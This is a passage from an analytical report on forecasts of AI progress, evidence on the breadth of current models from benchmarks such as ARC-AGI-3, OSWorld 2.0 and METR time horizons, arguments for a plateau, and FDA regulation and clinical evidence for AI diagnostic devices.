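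Sarma and colleagues give more weight to the recent shift, because forecasts from expert surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved to earlier dates. This is a fair point, but the agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent. Forecasters on Metaculus read the surveys, and survey respondents see the same news as everyone else.

**How the question is worded.** The institute that runs the LEAP panel described three ways AI might develop by 2030 and asked experts what share of panelists would eventually say that events had most resembled each one. The average expert expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen. It corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement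 of the panel.

The share of panelists an expert expects to call progress rapid differs from the probability that expert gives to rapid progress. An expert who feels certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer "23%" while giving rapid progress almost no chance. LEAP's AGI question avoids this problem because experts give the probability of one defined event, that most panelists will agree AGI exists. But this event depends on the panel's future opinion, so AGI could exist for some years before a majority accepted it.

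Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no comparable forecasts with known outcomes to calibrate predictions of AGI, whereas meteorologists can check their forecasts against the next day's weather. They also found that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions. Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement.

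### Forecasters have often underestimated recent progress

In the last few years, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in shorter-range predictions, which can already be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the institute's later review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median LEAP expert was again substantially underestimating progress.

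The record before 2022 is different. Grace and colleagues report that, of the 18 tasks AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and its later surveys, respondents had moved 15 to later dates and only 3 to earlier ones. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had apparently expected many specific achievements too soon. The caution is therefore a recent pattern, and forecasts can't be corrected as if it were a constant bias.

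The record of underestimates is also mostly about benchmarks. Developers work hard to improve benchmark scores, and we cannot infer from a gold medal in mathematics when a machine will outperform the best accountants and social workers. The underestimates are a good reason to raise LEAP's 40%, but not by any particular amount.

Some forecasters now expect much faster change. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 "after all". He means a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The most influential new evidence was a report by the research group METR, which found that development at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic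 redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence is.

Mother Jones describes the people raising the alarm as a small community whose premises other experts dispute. The wider field was doubtful when AI Impacts last reported on this in detail. Of the 299 researchers it asked in 2023 about the argument for an intelligence explosion, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct and 47% thought it unlikely. If Kokotajlo is right, the surveys measure little that is relevant to forecasting everyday AI in 2050.

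### What the answers imply about narrow AI

The LEAP experts' other 60% covers every outcome short of AGI, including AI that isn't specialised, so it can't be read as a forecast of narrow AI. AI could also still be narrow after HLMI arrives. AI Impacts asks when "machines", in the plural, will be able to do every task, and its question about occupations only requires that machines *could be built* for each one. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would "collectively" be able to perform almost all economically relevant work. Thousands of separate programs and robots, each limited to its own job, would satisfy all three definitions. Most respondents probably imagine something more general, but nobody asked them. Metaculus requires a single system, so its forecast comes closer to being about generality.

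These forecasts do not show what hospitals or factories will buy. The AI Impacts survey deliberately excludes adoption, and the Metaculus questions cover only whether a system exists. LEAP has asked about use, but over a short period. Portfolio reports that LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. Even these figures do not distinguish workers who use a general assistant from workers whose software uses the same model to fill in one kind of form.

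The surveys are therefore weak evidence about model scope and almost no evidence about product scope or permitted scope. They do hint at how the four sectors may differ. In 2023 AI Impacts' respondents expected truck driving to be automatable well before surgery. They placed wiring a new house among the last of the 39 tasks, along with proving publishable mathematical theorems and solving a famous open problem, but expected machines to fold laundry much sooner. If they are right, physical jobs will stay hardest to automate where the surroundings differ every time, and factories and warehouses can be arranged to keep the surroundings the same.

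## Is AI capability already too broad to be called narrow, and will the trend last?

Surveys record what people expect of AI, but researchers can also test the models directly. In late 2026 these tests leave little doubt that a single model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract, reading a chart and working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. That range puts it at G.3 or higher on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, beyond narrow AI. It is much less clear how well such models handle work unlike their training data, and whether they will keep improving at anything like the recent pace.

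### How one model comes to do many tasks

The breadth starts with the pre-training data, which include court judgments, recipes, chemistry lectures and posts about printer faults. To predict missing text in all of these, a model has to learn something about law, cooking, chemistry and printers.

An AI model doesn't have to learn each subject from nothing, because many tasks have parts in common. A neural network passes data through layers of simple units. In an image model, as Bengio and colleagues explain, the first layers might detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Nobody programs these features. A feature that helps the model find the edge of a bicycle wheel can also help it find the edge of a bone. Likewise, a language model can use grammar it learned from novels to read a contract.

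The user then selects a task by describing it. The model continues the text of the prompt, so if the prompt is a request for a French translation followed by an English paragraph, the most likely continuation is that paragraph in French. Switching tasks doesn't change the model's weights. A supervised X-ray classifier can't be given a new task this way, because it can only return one of a fixed set of labels.

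A freshly pre-trained model doesn't follow instructions reliably, so developers train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. People may rate the answers, or a program called a verifier may check them. Training with verifiers has produced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning model compared a pencil, a candle and coffee beans with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

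Tools also extend a model's range to include much of what ordinary software can do. Developers connect the model to a search engine, a code interpreter or a computer's screen and keyboard, and software called scaffolding feeds each result back into the prompt so that the model can choose its next step. A model that makes mistakes in long division, for example, can write a short program to do the division.

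### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

All of this explains how a model can do many tasks that resemble those in its training data. Evidence about other tasks is harder to get, partly because most developers do not track or disclose whether test questions were in the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for the benefits of reasoning comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about whether those benefits extend to fields such as law.

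ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is an attempt to test this directly. It consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules, and even the goal, by acting and seeing what happens. People with no prior knowledge solved every game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news report on the launch in March 2026. ARC Prize scores each level by efficiency:

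score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. So a low score can mean that the AI failed a game or that it solved the game using many more actions than a person needs.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. A revision of the benchmark's paper in April gave 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called that result both scandalously bad and scandalously good, because people reliably score above 90% but the company's previous model had scored only 0.43% three months earlier. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model.

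Astra's better-known score is 99.9%, and the difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each game state and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than its best Standard result.

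The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with similar settings. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings open to every customer are fair, but a harness built with knowledge of the benchmark is not. An experiment with Duke University shows why he distinguishes between them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built a harness by hand, and 0% on a game new to it. Most of the skill in that experiment came from the researchers, and the model with its harness was about as narrow as a chess engine.

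Astra's results are better evidence of generality. On the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median human player in a baseline of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

It is still unclear whether developers have trained their models on games of this type. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although his test cannot show what data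 Anthropic used. More generally, Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that contamination of the training data is widespread. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months.

The most plausible reading is that current models transfer well to new problems of a familiar kind, and less well as the kind becomes unfamiliar. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize notes, while a classroom has neither. Still, a program that can only do the job it was built for could not achieve even the weaker result on Witness.

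### Where broad models still fail

General models can fail in ways that seem strange to anyone who expects them to be equally capable at every task. Bengio and colleagues mention agents disrupted by a pop-up advertisement, and models that became less accurate at mathematics when a problem included irrelevant details. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

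In February 2026 the same report listed tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including multi-day projects without supervision, useful housework with a robot, and mathematics that requires novel insight. The last of these already looks outdated, since in July Alberto mentioned in passing that AI had refuted an Erdős conjecture (an open problem posed by Paul Erdős).

The best test of ordinary office work is *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators. Its 108 tasks cover seven professional domains and take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the first OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading the amount from messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and finding an employee's details in an old report. A new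 email changes the situation halfway through. Only the user can resolve one inconsistency, and a simulated user answers if the agent asks.

The researchers grade the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the models they tested, passed 54.8% of the checkpoints on average but completed only 20.6% of tasks in full. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, counts only fully completed tasks in its main chart. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on an updated version of the first OSWorld, where tasks rarely involve more than two applications.

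The agents usually failed because they forgot constraints from the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted without checking. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. These general weaknesses appeared in every kind of task that depended on keeping track of hidden information. The agents seldom failed because they clicked in the wrong place or wrote bad code.

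Newer results are higher, but nobody has measured them on equal terms. The software company Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion and 77.9% partial credit. Anthropic reported these figures itself after modifying the tasks and the grading, so they cannot be compared directly with 20.6%. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reports 28.25% full completion for its own agent, at $15.70 per task. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to the leaderboard, Astra's result comes from a subset of the tasks. Agents have probably improved since June, but by an unknown amount.

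Partial-credit scores are a better guide to breadth than full-completion scores. A single model that gets more than half of the checkpoints right in creative production, engineering, business and personal administration is not narrow. Full-completion scores are more useful to an employer who wants to know whether the model needs supervision. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* noted in late October that the company had published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of such work.

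### What a time horizon measures

For the trend over several years, the most widely used measure is the "time horizon" that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

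P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success. With β at 0.6, roughly the average METR found, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; agents are usually several times faster. The agent's success rate on such tasks averages about 50%, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

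Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives this estimate a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At 80% success, the model's horizon was only about 70 minutes. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May but warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The chart therefore cannot show whether the trend has continued since then.

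The trend was steep up to that point. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, since 2023. METR says it has seen no evidence that the growth is slowing.

Software could be an exception, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, using published benchmark scores and rougher estimates of human time. Science questions, competition mathematics and programming had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's driving software improved more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential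 in any of these domains.

METR lists good reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. It had only one or two benchmarks for computer use and had to estimate how long many of the tasks take people. Researchers may also build benchmarks mainly where they expect quick progress, which would bias the sample. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly cover.

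### How slow would progress have to be to miss 2050?

A full working year is about 2,000 hours. To get there from a 12-hour horizon takes

log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings.

The table starts the clock in October 2026. This slightly favours the sceptic, because Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February.

| Time per doubling | Comparable rate | Time needed | A working year by |
|---|---|---|---|
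| 4 months | METR's software tasks since 2023, roughly | 2.5 years | spring 2029 |
| 7 months | METR's software tasks since 2019 | 4.3 years | early 2031 |
| 20 months | Tesla's driving software | 12.3 years | early 2039 |
| 24 months | A little slower than Tesla's | 14.8 years | mid-2041 |
| 39 months | Nothing that METR measured | 24 years | late 2050 |

Horizons would fail to reach a working year by the end of 2050 only if doublings took more than about 39 months on average, or stopped. A gradual slowdown would have to be severe to delay them that long. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 50% longer than the one before, horizons would still reach a working year in 2039.

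The result depends on the starting point. From the 80% horizon of 70 minutes, reaching a working year takes 10.7 doublings, so the average doubling time has to stay below about 27 months. In the worst case in METR's comparison, computer use starts 100 times lower, which means 14 doublings and a limit of about 21 months. If computer use also improved only as fast as Tesla's software, it would reach a working year in early 2050, with less than a year to spare. The factor of 100 is from March 2025 and may be out of date, but under these assumptions a miss is at least conceivable.

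Even a 2,000-hour horizon would not settle whether AI was narrow, because a horizon measures how long a job AI can do, not how many kinds of job it can do. A program that could carry out a year's worth of chess analysis as one coherent project would still be at G.1, while a model that could do ten-minute jobs in every occupation would be extremely general. The calculation only tests the claim that machines will be confined to short, simple jobs.

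The tasks are also cleaner than real work. METR chooses self-contained tasks that a program can mark, and it compares the agents with people who have little context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Requiring only a 50% success rate is also generous. Extending Opus 4.6's curve to 99% success would give a horizon of well under a minute, though METR does not report a 99% figure and says it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately.

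### The case for a plateau

The exponential growth in horizons has depended on exponential growth in computing power and training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. These rates cannot last until 2050, since fivefold growth for 24 years would multiply computing power by roughly 60 quadrillion.

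A shortage of **data** may be the first constraint, as in CFG's Plateau scenario. Developers have responded by training models on artificial data and on problems whose answers a program can check. Since early 2025, more of the improvement has come from this later stage of training and from giving models more computing time to answer. This is a convincing solution for mathematics and code but a weaker one for nursing or teaching, where good answers are hard to check, so a shortage of data could leave models broad but very uneven.

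Chips and power look sufficient for a few more years. Bengio and colleagues conclude that growth at recent rates is technically feasible until about 2030, but they put the total increase at 125-fold in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another. These figures correspond to three and five years of fivefold annual growth.

**Money** could run out sooner. The computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If customers do not pay enough to justify this, companies could cut back sharply. So far they have increased spending, according to figures from the Government Office for Science. But heavy spending shows only that investors expect a return, and they have been wrong about new technologies before.

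If computing power stopped growing, AI could still improve through better methods, which reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year, according to estimates that Bengio and colleagues cite. If progress depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of methods, better methods account for between 30% and 53% of recent growth on a logarithmic scale. Without more computing power, a seven-month doubling time would therefore lengthen to 13 to 23 months. That is well within the 39-month limit, although the slow end would miss the stricter limit for computer use. This estimate is rough and probably a little optimistic, because AI companies use most of their computing power for research, so a shortage of chips would also slow the search for better methods.

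Some critics expect a plateau because they think the method itself is wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world behaves. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that neural networks extrapolate poorly beyond their training examples and also need explicit symbols and rules. He disputed that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026).

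ARC Prize found that, on ARC-AGI-3, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models of how they worked, writing the mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it made up as it went. When researchers let it run code, it wrote separate programs to find a path through a maze, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a language model cannot form a working model of a new environment. But the games are far simpler than a kitchen, and LeCun's point about the physical world still has force, since the models that control robots cope badly with odd shapes and unexpected events. Marcus could fairly reply that Astra succeeded by writing down symbols and rules, which he said such systems would need, but if so, developers have found a way to get a neural network to produce them.

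Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025, when 76% of respondents to a survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants, two-thirds of them academics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% believed a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. The panel's researchers named long-term planning, continuous learning and lasting memory of events as weaknesses of current systems, and the failures in *OSWorld 2.0* a year later suggest that they were right at least about planning.

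However, the question was about scaling alone, and developers have since relied heavily on other techniques. It was also about AGI, so even if all 76% are correct, the models of 2050 could still handle work in dozens of fields.

A plateau lasting decades would have a precedent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has drawn up four scenarios for AI in 2030, and Bengio and colleagues include all four in their report as plausible. The historical comparison for the scenario in which progress stalls is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Airliners fly no faster today, so this is better support for a long plateau than anything in CFG's scenario. But airliners also kept the speed they had gained. In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI can still quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours,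 although it makes things up, loses track of long tasks and needs a person to check its work. If progress had stopped in 2026 and never resumed, buyers in 2050 would still be choosing among general but unreliable models.

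## What do the AI systems used in medical diagnosis show?

The use of AI is better documented publicly in medical diagnosis than in factories, warehouses or schools. Companies that sell diagnostic software in the United States usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Nearly all of them are specialised, but the list leaves out the general chatbots that patients and doctors also use for diagnosis.

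### What the FDA has authorised

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) put the number of AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list at about 1,450 in June 2026. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 in mid-October, all for decisions the FDA had made by the end of June. Part of the increase probably comes from reporting delays, because the FDA adds some devices only after publishing a summary of the decision.

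There are fewer products than entries, because a new version of a device can get its own entry. Alshahrani estimates there are 1,195 distinct devices. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries, cardiology for 10% and neurology for 5%. The FDA authorised 18 devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted the 1,357 entries on the January list by function and found that 57.5% acquired or interpreted images and signals, and another 28% produced a risk score, an alert or a prediction. About a quarter of Alshahrani's entries are ultrasound machines, CT scanners and other imaging equipment with AI inside, rather than separate software. The AI typically removes noise from the picture or helps position the patient. The list records permission to sell, so it can't show how many hospitals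 use any of these devices.

### How the 510(k) route works

The FDA cleared 96% of the entries through a procedure called 510(k). The maker picks a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The maker also submits performance tests, but usually does not have to show that patients do better with the new device.

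A device without a predicate must take a harder route. For a low- or moderate-risk device, the maker can submit a De Novo request, and the FDA may then create a new category with its own rules. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Only 61 of the 1,614 entries took either route.

Once the FDA creates a device category, other companies can follow quickly. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams when a CT scan suggests a blocked large artery. According to Alshahrani, this created the category for triage and notification software, and the FDA has since cleared 85 more devices in it from 27 groups of manufacturers.

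This system favours specialised products. A program that claimed to diagnose any condition would have no predicate, because nobody has legally sold such a program. Makers must also gather evidence for each finding separately, and they generally need a new clearance for a significant change unless the FDA agreed to a plan for it in advance. Adding a few findings at a time is therefore easier than seeking clearance for all of them at once. Aidoc, an Israeli company that makes triage software, has 35 entries on the list but only six product names, mostly because it sought clearance for one finding after another.

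### A foundation model that can only raise flags

In its June report, the Congressional Research Service found no generative AI device that the FDA appeared to have authorised. By then, the FDA had cleared several Aidoc products built on CARE, the company's own foundation model. These facts are consistent because "foundation model" and "generative AI" mean different things.

"Foundation model" describes how developers make a model, while "generative" means that the model produces new text, images or other content. The models behind ChatGPT are both. A classifier assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories, and developers can fine-tune a foundation model to do only that. Aidoc's products check a CT scan for a list of findings and flag any they detect. They also show the radiologist one slice of the scan, but they select it from the original images, so they appear to fall outside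 the FDA's definition of generative AI, which covers models that produce synthetic content.

Aidoc says the first CARE product flagged only rib fractures. On 7 January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared another that looks for eleven conditions in CT scans of the body, including appendicitis, a blocked bowel and a fractured pelvis. The radiologist gets a notification for each suspected condition, with a low-quality preview marked as not for diagnosis. The software can't remove a scan from the queue or move it down, and the radiologist must still read the full images.

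The predicate for this product was another Aidoc tool, which flags only aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. Aortic dissection is not one of the eleven conditions, but the FDA accepted that the two products had the same intended use because both alert a specialist to something urgent on a CT scan. In March the FDA used the same predicate to clear another CARE product, which flags four findings, including a collapsed lung. So 510(k) restricts a company to one kind of job more than to one disease. A company could not rely on this predicate for software that makes the diagnosis instead of alerting a specialist.

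Aidoc tested the January product on 1,769 different scans from six American sites. It used 280 scans for each condition, with some scans used for several conditions. Three senior radiologists decided which scans were positive. Depending on the condition, the software flagged 94% to 99% of the positive scans and left 96% to 99% of the negative ones unflagged.

These figures look reassuring one condition at a time. If errors on the eleven conditions were independent, however, the software would raise at least one false flag on about 24% of scans that showed none of them:

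1 − (0.985 × 0.957 × … × 0.964) ≈ 0.24

The calculation multiplies all eleven rates of correctly unflagged scans. The errors probably cluster on the same difficult scans, which would lower the figure, and the software has other settings that produce fewer false flags but miss more cases. Still, each added finding brings its own false alarms, so a product that covers many findings needs higher accuracy on each one than a single-finding product does. Aidoc claims, based on its own comparison, that its product raises roughly a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition tools.

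CARE is broader than any product Aidoc has built on it. That doesn't make it general-purpose by the test proposed for 2050, because Aidoc's clearances are evidence that it can interpret images, but not that it can write or calculate. CARE probably belongs at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level G.2, with models that do a set of closely related tasks.

This may change soon. When Aidoc announced the January clearance, it said it expected to extend CARE to all CT and X-ray work within 18 months and was developing software to draft radiology reports. That software would generate text, and the FDA has apparently not cleared any product that does so.

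### Generative devices and the limits of intended use

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and it leaves open whether its ideas would require new laws.

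A company might seek clearance for a chatbot that advises patients recovering from knee surgery. The company can declare that use, but a patient can still ask about chest pain, and the underlying model can probably answer. The FDA usually tests a representative sample of inputs and outputs, which works for a triage tool that takes in CT scans and returns flags. The FDA acknowledges that this method may be impractical for a chatbot because the range of possible conversations is too large. In November 2025, its outside advisers discussed a hypothetical chatbot that treated depression, and Mondaq reports that experts warned of "scope creep", the use of such a device beyond its intended purpose.

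The discussion paper sorts generative software by how much it does, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. It then borrows from how medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, reasoning and safe behaviour. Its maker would then check it on real or realistic cases, perhaps by running it silently alongside clinicians or having it talk to actors who play patients.

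This could greatly affect how much an AI system is permitted to do, because a medical licence doesn't list the conditions a doctor may diagnose. If the FDA assessed AI in the same way, it might eventually permit one system to do much of a general practitioner's diagnostic work. The FDA hasn't proposed anything so broad. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), it would still evaluate the finished device against a stated intended use, with more evidence required for higher risks. A company that makes a foundation model could file technical information for device makers to cite, but filing would not authorise the model itself for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

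The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz is sceptical because, in her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this even where its own guidance allows it. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance followed years later.

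In March 2026 the FDA gave its "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI's generative AI app for patients. The designation offers faster review but is not permission to sell. After the August paper, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way".

### Evidence for the specialised systems

Breast screening provides the best evidence that a specialised system can help. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

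Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings. A higher detection rate can mean that screening finds more harmless tumours, so the number of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds is a more important result. *The Lancet* published it in January 2026. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, which showed that the new method was no worse, but not that it was better. The trial has not shown whether the software reduces deaths.

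Few specialised products have evidence this good. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Most of these trials measured accuracy, and only three had a main endpoint that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

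The number of devices with outcome trials is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that began abroad or after clearance. But even if they missed nine trials out of ten, about 98% of the devices would still have no trial on patient outcomes. They point out that a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that the FDA's oversight is poor.

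Specialised software can also fail badly. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

Restricting what effective software is permitted to do can also reduce its benefit. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 38 studies of triage software. Systems that reordered the radiologist's queue cut the time to a finished report by 43.7%, while systems that only sent a notification cut it by 7.6%, although the studies may differ in other ways. Aidoc's clearances for CARE cover only notification, so hospitals that want the larger reduction have a reason to press for wider permission.

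### General models on diagnostic cases

General models have produced their most impressive results on written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which the doctor or AI system being tested reads a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests at a price before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors with different roles, one of whom challenges the leading diagnosis. Using OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, or 85.5% in its most expensive setting, while 21 practising doctors working alone averaged 20%.

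The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they were generalists and could not look anything up or ask a colleague. The cases were also rare and puzzling, whereas most people who visit a clinic have common illnesses or are well. These objections weaken the claim that the system is four times better than a doctor, but they don't weaken the evidence that it is broad. The cases came from many branches of medicine, and o3, which was not built for diagnosis, solved 78.6% of them without the panel.

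Newer systems also order and interpret tests. Yi and colleagues describe MIRA, an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to work through simulated emergency visits in a copy of a hospital's records system. It chose from more than 85,000 possible clinical actions and reached the right diagnosis 88.9% of the time. The test included only eight diagnoses, so it is stronger evidence that a general model can follow a long clinical process than that it can recognise a wide range of diseases.

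On medical images, general models have done worse. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues gave 50 difficult scans to radiologists, trainees and the leading general models. The radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Models have improved since then, so the gap may now be much smaller. But Yi and colleagues report that models trained on medical images and text came close to specialised classifiers on chest X-rays without any examples of the specific task. Other foundation models, which mark out structures in medical images, did well on flat images but had trouble with three-dimensional CT and MRI scans.

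Tests on prepared cases provide little evidence of what happens when a busy clinician has to decide whether to believe the software. Yi and colleagues summarise a review of 20 studies of AI agents in medicine. Of those studies, 65% used synthetic or curated data, and none was a prospective trial at several centres.

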